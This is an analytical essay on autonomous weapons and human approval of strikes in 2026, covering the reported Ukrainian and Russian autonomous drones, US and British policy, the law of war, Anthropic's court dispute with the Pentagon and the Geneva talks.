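On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to kill Russian soldiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said the drones flew to a set area in a "Terminator" mode, searched it and attacked whatever they found, with no video or radio link to their operators.

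Kokhanovskyy was describing a test that he said took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. His dating is vague, because Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. A few commentaries, including Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, leave out the date, which makes the test read like a new operation.

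The result is based on a later inspection, in which operators flew ordinary drones over the area and saw, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, notes that nobody has published video of the attacks. Shells or piloted drones could have caused the same losses on such heavily contested ground. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has said he would like Ukraine to allow more autonomy. His account is plausible, since the technology exists, but he is the main source for both the test and its result.

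The test seems to have remained a one-off because Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision. Major Danylo Polozhukho, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his soldiers use software that locks onto targets and steers the drone for the last few metres, but do not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the Russian case is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing Russian drone, exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been choosing its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators:

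- Wreckage of Molniya drones that had struck the city contained cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- It carried a small Nvidia computer with terrain images for navigation.
- The computer also held code specifying the kinds of object to recognise and attack.

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but a cruise missile also flies to a programmed point without a pilot. The claim that this drone was choosing a target depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved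 in a particular attack, and that applies here.

People chose the filling station, and the software was meant to pick a target there, such as a propane tank. Before it could, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore probably a navigation failure, not a mistake in recognising a target. But with no link to the drone, an operator could not have diverted it.

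The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the deaths the first documented among civilians from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing Molniya drones of this kind in Zaporizhzhia since May. People there now prop plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that his country had also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

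### A planned American command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the US armed forces. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command would be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

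The command does not exist yet. A memorandum issued the same day set up Project Agincourt to prepare it by 1 October 2027. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its head, and Congress may have to legislate before the command can have its own budget and buying powers. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with weaker buying powers.

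So far the plan is about money, purchasing and organisation. The word "autonomous" in the new command's name covers resupply boats and reconnaissance vehicles as well as weapons. A robotic gun could belong to the command and still need an officer's approval for every shot. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is separate from the reorganisation. But the Army has told its staff to speed up work on "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, so that they can be fielded by the 2028 budget year.

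### What the exceptions have in common

| Weapon | What people set | What the machine picks | Main reason for not asking each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Mode, target criteria and defended area | An incoming object | Seconds or minutes of warning |
| Harpy | Search area and radar signals | A radar | Unknown position and brief signals |
| Drones with last-stage guidance | The individual target | The path to it | Jamming |
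| Ukrainian test, as claimed | Search area | Soldiers and vehicles | Jamming |
| Russian Molniya, as reported | The filling station | An object there | Jamming |

No single condition explains all these cases. Phalanx crews have almost no time to decide, while Harpy may circle for hours. The established systems all target machines with distinctive speeds or signals, usually in places with few civilians. Aircrews can be at risk even there, as the Patriot losses showed, because a friendly aircraft may briefly look like a missile. Most strikes planned with software such as Maven or Gospel don't meet these conditions, and when the target is a building, someone usually has time to check it.

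The 2026 reports depart from this pattern in different ways. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the Ukrainian drones hunted people and could not have responded to a soldier trying to surrender or a Ukrainian patrol entering the area. The Molniya flew into a city full of civilians. Its target was also fixed, so the Russian operators had time to study the filling station and choose an exact aim point before launch. Letting the software choose on arrival mainly let the drone adjust its aim without a radio link that the Ukrainians could jam.

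## What do law and policy require of the person who decides?

International law imposes duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but no treaty in force expressly requires a person to approve each strike. US policy does not require it either. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase they do not define, and they do not cover most software that only recommends targets. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

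### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians, even when the target is lawful.

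The fullest written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- decide against the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

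Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The words "plan or decide" cover more people than the officer who approves the strike. In the case of the missile launcher on a lorry, they probably cover the staff who validated the target and drafted the strike option, as well as the target engagement authority. Governments knew that the duties could apply to junior ranks. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it entered a reservation limiting these duties to commanders of a battalion or larger unit, which it withdrew in 2005.

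Britain declared on ratification that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. It added that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them. An officer who acts on good intelligence therefore doesn't break the rule just because it turns out to be mistaken. But software can change what is feasible. If an analyst can open the intercepted call behind a recommendation in a minute, an officer with an hour to spare has little excuse for not asking about it, while a crew with 40 seconds before a missile arrives has a much better excuse.

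The proportionality rule sets no fixed limit on civilian deaths. Ten expected civilian deaths might be lawful in a strike on a headquarters directing an offensive and unlawful in a strike on one junior fighter. The American threshold of 30 casualties in 2003 and the limits that Israeli officers described were internal rules, the first about who had to approve a strike and the second about what staff could attack. A strike below such a limit can still be unlawful, so someone has to compare the expected harm with the value of each target.

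### States outside the Protocol

Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. Governments outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they accept them as binding. The United States and Israel accept distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary law, though they dispute some of the Protocol's wording. Since neither the United States nor Iran is a party, most of the targeting rules in their 2026 war come from customary law.

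One of these disputes, over whether attackers must presume that a person is a civilian, matters for software that scores people. The Protocol requires that presumption in case of doubt. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon at first denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It revised the manual in July 2023 to direct decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A high score from a program like Lavender is some indication that a person is not protected, but how far it can overcome the presumption depends on how often such scores are wrong. The person approving the strike would need to know that error rate.

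### Does the law need a human decision?

The argument that it does starts from the kind of judgement involved. There is no common unit for comparing a dead family with a destroyed radar, so deciding what is "excessive" means weighing values in a particular situation. Before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. Someone who activates a weapon without knowing which target it will strike can't weigh the harm from that strike. The duty to cancel an attack also seems to assume that somebody can learn of a mistake and act on it.

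One argument is that the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I bind people, so the law needs a person who is answerable for using the weapon. The Pentagon holds in its manual that the rules impose obligations on persons and that a weapon does not have to make legal determinations itself. A commander must judge whether it is lawful to release a particular weapon in a given place for a given time. Artillery officers already fire at positions they can't see, and a crew may have no way to recall a missile after launch. Article 57 doesn't specify how narrow the decision has to be.

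Which side is right depends on how much can change between the decision and the explosion. If a commander sends a radar-hunting drone over empty sea for ten minutes, the risk at launch is a good guide to the risk at impact. If the drone circles over a city for six hours, the commander's estimate will soon be out of date because people will come and go near every possible target. The reply is therefore convincing for the short flight over sea but weak for the long one over the city. Existing law probably limits where and for how long armed forces can use autonomous weapons, without requiring a person to approve every attack.

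This argument hardly applies to decision-support software. With the Maven Smart System or Gospel, a person decides and is answerable, which should satisfy both sides. But the duty to verify the target is separate. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has made a human decision but may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. Answerability is also limited because war-crimes prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, or sometimes recklessness. An officer who honestly believes a mistaken recommendation is therefore unlikely to be convicted, although the state may still be responsible for the strike.

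### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012, and the current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The central sentence, nearly identical in both versions, requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

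That sentence requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement, and other clauses deal with training them to do so. The judgement is over "the use of force", which can mean sending a weapon into an area as well as choosing each target. The department again left "appropriate" undefined, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition that human judgement has value but criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity. An open term can be defended because the same rule has to cover a ship's gun with seconds to react and a drone that can search for hours, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

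The rest of the directive shows that a person need not approve each attack, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second.

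The reviewers must check that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and that, if it cannot, it will stop or get further input from its operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Later they need evidence of realistic testing, adequate training and controls that operators can understand. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

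Some weapons do not need these reviews. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If US forces used the systems described earlier, they would probably fall into these categories:

| System | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
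| Drone that steers itself into a lorry the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | Not required for defence against urgent or massed attacks |
| Drone like Harpy, sent to find any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Required before development and before use |
| Drone sent to find and attack soldiers | Autonomous | Required before development and before use |
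| Maven Smart System recommending a target | Probably not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

US policy does not forbid an autonomous weapon that targets people. Such a weapon would have to pass both reviews or get a waiver, because the exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.

### Software that falls outside

The exclusions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) included mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed drones. In 2023 the department added autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This puts most decision-support software outside the directive, even when it identifies and ranks the targets that people then attack.

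The line between what the directive covers and what it exempts is less clear than the list suggests. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose own software finds, identifies and prioritises possible targets, so the directive could cover a recognition model inside a missile launcher but exempt the same model in a headquarters. The Maven Smart System can also send fire orders straight to the artillery's control system. A lawyer could argue that this makes it part of a weapon system, a term the Pentagon's dictionary defines to include equipment related to a weapon.

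Under the directive, developers of a weapon must give trained operators a display they can readily understand and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Because of the exemption, the directive does not require either of these from developers of a targeting platform. It also does not require them to show senior reviewers how long an approving officer will have to decide or what evidence will be on the screen. The law of war, the rules of engagement and the department's general principles on AI still apply to them.

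The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, whose drone crew fired on the convoy in Afghanistan in 2001.

### British policy

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, uses a similarly open phrase, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The defence ministry explained that this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set in advance. The second option would allow a weapon to pick its own target within those limits. The ministry also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. That statement goes further than the American directive, but its scope depends on what "fully" means.

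A more important difference is that British rules also cover military AI outside weapons. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a set of rules on dependable AI that apply across defence. These rules should cover a British program that recommends targets, even if nobody would call it a weapon. Because Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, its officers must also follow Article 57 as treaty law. Neither the 2022 policy nor the Protocol expressly requires a person to approve each strike.

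### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon announced in a January 2026 memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as people intend. Both statements appear in an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

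In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It also says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which describes current practice rather than what might replace it. Outsiders can't easily compare the two because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

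President Trump then ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Under the 2024 defence authorisation act, the department must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

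### What the auditors found

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. Some identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or improve tactical decisions. The auditors surveyed one official from each project about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. The tenets include oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use.

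Most of the ten officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. KJZZ also reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division could hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to define the oversight office's duties more clearly and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

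Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have planned its monitoring. The survey also measured compliance with guidelines, so a poor answer doesn't mean that a system is unlawful. The legal status of the tenets may matter more than the percentages. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Such guidelines make up much of the AI-specific policy for targeting software that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover.

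### Bills in Congress

Congress could turn these policies into law. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation. It does not appear to have passed. Such a restriction would go further than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a whole type of weapon in advance. It would change little for the Maven Smart System, where a person already authorises the strike.

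The defence authorisation bill is the more likely route because Congress passes one every year. By July 2026 the House and the Senate each had a version of the 2027 bill, and Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interpreted both as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging legislators to put strong limits in that bill. The clearest requirement of human action in an earlier act concerns nuclear weapons. In the 2025 act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. This was a statement of policy and did not cover ordinary air strikes.

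### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and the removal of both limits, according to CSIS. No American law bans autonomous weapons outright, so lawful use would include some weapons that Anthropic wanted to rule out. The existing terms did not prevent the Pentagon from using Claude with the Maven Smart System, in which people approve the strikes.

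Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that the government would stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two statutes.

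The courts reached opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one designation. The statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing limits in a contract was neither. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
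- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fitted those words. Good intentions made no difference, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges.

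Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority worried that software might refuse a task during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

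The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude even though the government lost in California. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before the required review and that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

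The cases concern what the government can do to a supplier that insists on a human decision, and neither court had to decide whether the law of war requires one. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, and a treaty limited to those weapons would not cover most decision-support software.

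The Seventh Review Conference began on 16 November with majority support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text was cut back on the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two o'clock, the draft still included wording to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

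Under the final mandate, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". According to Anews, the ICRC regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument.

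Nearly 100 countries at the conference favoured negotiating binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Russia resisted any negotiations, and the United States opposed a binding mandate. Løvold blames both for weakening the text. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, said that Russia obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

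Britain's position is harder to establish. Antena 3 lists it with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one. Some of these governments may have preferred a non-binding text but been willing to accept a protocol if others did.

If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any party could still block it. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which the United States and Russia never joined.

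## Why did commanders and governments keep the decision?

Once a person has approved a target, the Maven Smart System can already send the fire order to the artillery's control system. Removing the approval step would probably take little new engineering, so a lack of technology cannot be the whole reason people still approve strikes. Commanders and governments also had to decide how much a mistake would matter. They worked in organisations that run on the authority of named officers, and they feared the political damage of a bad strike and the question of who would be held responsible for the deaths. They gave up approval mainly where they could lose a ship or a drone while waiting for a person, and where they could describe the target in advance.

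### Adams's forecast of 2001

Adams (2001), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that weapons were becoming too fast, small and numerous for people to direct a battle. According to an Aviation Week summary that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum, Adams expected automated information systems to drive this change. Weapons would search for and analyse targets, help decide whether to attack, choose and release munitions, and report the results. Adams wrote that the difference between helping with an attack decision and making it "is a matter of programming".

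The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that technology could equip soldiers but not replace them. Adams replied that computers were still far from their theoretical limits. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes his warning that robotic weapons were leading to "a place where we may not want to go".

Some politicians were just as confident about the technology. In 2000 a Senate committee set goals for a third of American deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The armed forces met neither goal. Even if they had, people could still have made the targeting decisions, since a drone pilot can choose every target from a trailer thousands of miles away.

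Later writers added competition to the argument. Michael Saxon wrote in 2015 that if one side lets its machines decide, an opponent who keeps people in the process might find its own machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered". He and his co-author later conceded that such a battlefield was only an assumption, though they thought it a likely one. Breaking Defense (2019) raised the problem of thousands of kill chains running at once, and pointed out that missile salvos and massed cyberattacks already moved too fast for people. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, was more sceptical, because earlier analysts had also announced the end of the human role in war.

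Software now does much of what Adams listed. It searches for targets, analyses them, recommends weapons and helps to record the results. Adams treated having software make the decision as just one more programming task, but humans still decide on most strikes against people and ground targets.

### Prediction and judgement

One explanation is that a program can be very good at working out what is probably true but have no basis for choosing what to do about it. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay developed this argument from studies of how businesses use machine learning. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, which includes recognising an object in a photograph as well as forecasting, and "judgement" to mean saying how good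 or bad each possible outcome would be.

A small calculation shows why a decision needs both. Suppose a recognition model gives a probability *p* that a lorry is a missile launcher. Call the benefit of destroying a real launcher *B*, and the harm of destroying a civilian lorry *C*. On average, a strike does more good than harm if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

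A commander who considers the mistake nine times as bad as the success is good needs a model score above 90 per cent, and one who considers it 99 times as bad needs a score above 99 per cent. A score of 95 per cent therefore justifies the strike for the first commander but not for the second, and better photographs cannot settle which of them has the right values. A nearly perfect model would make this particular ratio unimportant, but someone would still have to decide whether the launcher was worth the lives of a family next door. That judgement is harder than applying the formula because *B* and *C* have no common scale, a problem that also affects the legal test of proportionality.

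Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that automated prediction increases the demand for human judgement, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. When predictions become easier to produce, an organisation makes more of them, and someone has to judge what is at stake in each. A staff that used to identify ten vehicles a day had at most ten strikes to consider. If software identifies a thousand, the staff may need far more judgement. On this argument automation makes people more important, whereas many policymakers assume that automated systems could simply replace soldiers, as Georgia Tech noted in publicising the research.

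The argument has an exception, which Goldfarb and Lindsay illustrate with medicine. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so the developers of a program can write the treatment in beforehand and the doctor has little to add. For diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies so much between patients that a doctor has to decide case by case. When people can define in advance what should happen, one judgement covers many cases, and decisions tend to move to the top of the organisation. When they can't, decisions spread to people lower down. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work along these lines:

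| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

This explains why a person has to weigh the outcomes at some point, but not when. According to officers, Israeli headquarters set a general limit on expected civilian deaths, so a person made the judgement before anyone considered the particular house. To explain why someone approves each strike, Goldfarb and Lindsay also need their claim that war is too varied and its information too unreliable for such rules to work well. That claim is plausible for fighting in a city but much weaker for defending a ship against an approaching missile.

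Their economic argument is more about what armed forces need than what they will do. An organisation can need more judgement and still use less of it, as the Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second checks suggest. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) acknowledge in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. They expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and chronic controversy as a result.

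### Commanders and their staffs

Armed forces also have habits that predate the software and favour human decisions. They give authority to people, and subordinates obey an order partly because of who gave it. Goldfarb and Lindsay list three tasks of command: defining the mission, managing operations and motivating the troops. They expect AI to help somewhat with managing operations. It offers little help in setting an operation's aims and limits, and it can't replace a leader who gives soldiers a reason to fight.

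US Marine Corps doctrine teaches officers that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and depends on experience, education and intelligence, according to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*. Officers trained on that principle would probably want to keep approving targets themselves even if tests showed that a program chose targets as well as they did. If this habit of thought is the main reason humans kept the decision, better software should make little difference to who approves targets.

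The British sociologist Anthony King argued in *Command* (2019) that generals now share much of their work with deputies and large staffs rather than deciding alone. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite his later article, *Digital Targeting* (2024), among the sources for their view that other military uses of AI may matter more than autonomous weapons. Together, these points suggest how an armed force can automate much of a decision without openly giving it up, since software can take over the staff's tasks while the commander keeps the same title and still signs the decision.

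Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) examines the staff's work, and he and Goldfarb summarise it as an explanation of why tools meant to reduce uncertainty also create it. Soldiers spend their time connecting systems, negotiating access to data, adapting programs and tracking down faulty settings. The staff of the 2003 targeting cell did similar work when they cut and pasted between tabs, as did the soldiers who revised the Maven Smart System every 90 days with engineers beside them. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that junior soldiers will need to be part strategist and part hacker, able to reprogram a system when something unexpected happens.

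If they are right, software should create about as much work at headquarters as it removes. The 18th Airborne Corps's small targeting cell seems to be a counterexample, although its published headcount doesn't measure the work engineers and data specialists did elsewhere. In any case, needing people to keep a system running is not a reason to have one of them approve each strike.

Technology has also helped senior officers take decisions away from junior ones. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* describes generals who use it to intervene from a distance in matters that people several ranks below them used to handle. Chuck Kamps, a professor at the Air Command and Staff College, compared the technology's attraction to that of crack cocaine. General Franks did this in October 2001, when he watched a Predator's video from Florida and ordered its operators to fire. In this case, information systems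 drew a more senior person into the decision, whereas Adams expected better systems to push people out.

### The political cost of a strike

Political leaders have their own reasons to keep the power to approve strikes. Missing a lorry seldom matters to a prime minister, but a bombed hospital can lose a government its allies or its majority at home. Similarly, the US Marine general Charles Krulak used the term "strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose small actions can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to exploit such effects, using disinformation and moral controversy to divide an alliance or turn a society against a war.

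If politics is the reason, the rank of the approver should depend much more on how badly a strike could damage the government than on how well software can identify the target. The 2003 rules support this, since the same casualty estimate reportedly sent an American strike to the defense secretary but a British one only to a military commander. The building and the bomb could have been identical, so neither the quality of the data nor the difficulty of the judgement explains the difference. The many approvals that drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia needed in 2011 and 2012 also fit this explanation, as does the 2025 decision to let commanders strike designated terrorists without asking the White House. That decision came from a different government that was willing to take more of the risk, although software still could not weigh civilian lives.

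Political risk explains less about routine strikes. When a Ukrainian officer at a command post approves an attack on a gun in a field, a mistake is unlikely to force anyone in Kyiv from office, yet the officer still makes the decision. Political risk seems to determine how senior the approver must be, but something else has to explain why a person approves the strike at all.

### Someone to answer for the deaths

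One possible reason is that a person can take responsibility for the decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, recalls a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

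He thinks software might have helped that day by merging the sensor reports and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat because, in his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use the whole situation to guess which, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns from its training.

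Ramos's own story fits poorly with the claim that people judge better than machines. He was an experienced officer with three sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. A machine given the same reports might have made the same mistake. The story is stronger evidence that a person can take responsibility for a decision afterwards. Ramos could explain what he had believed, accept blame and change how he led. A program can keep a log of its inputs, but nobody can discipline it, and it has no obligation to the wounded men.

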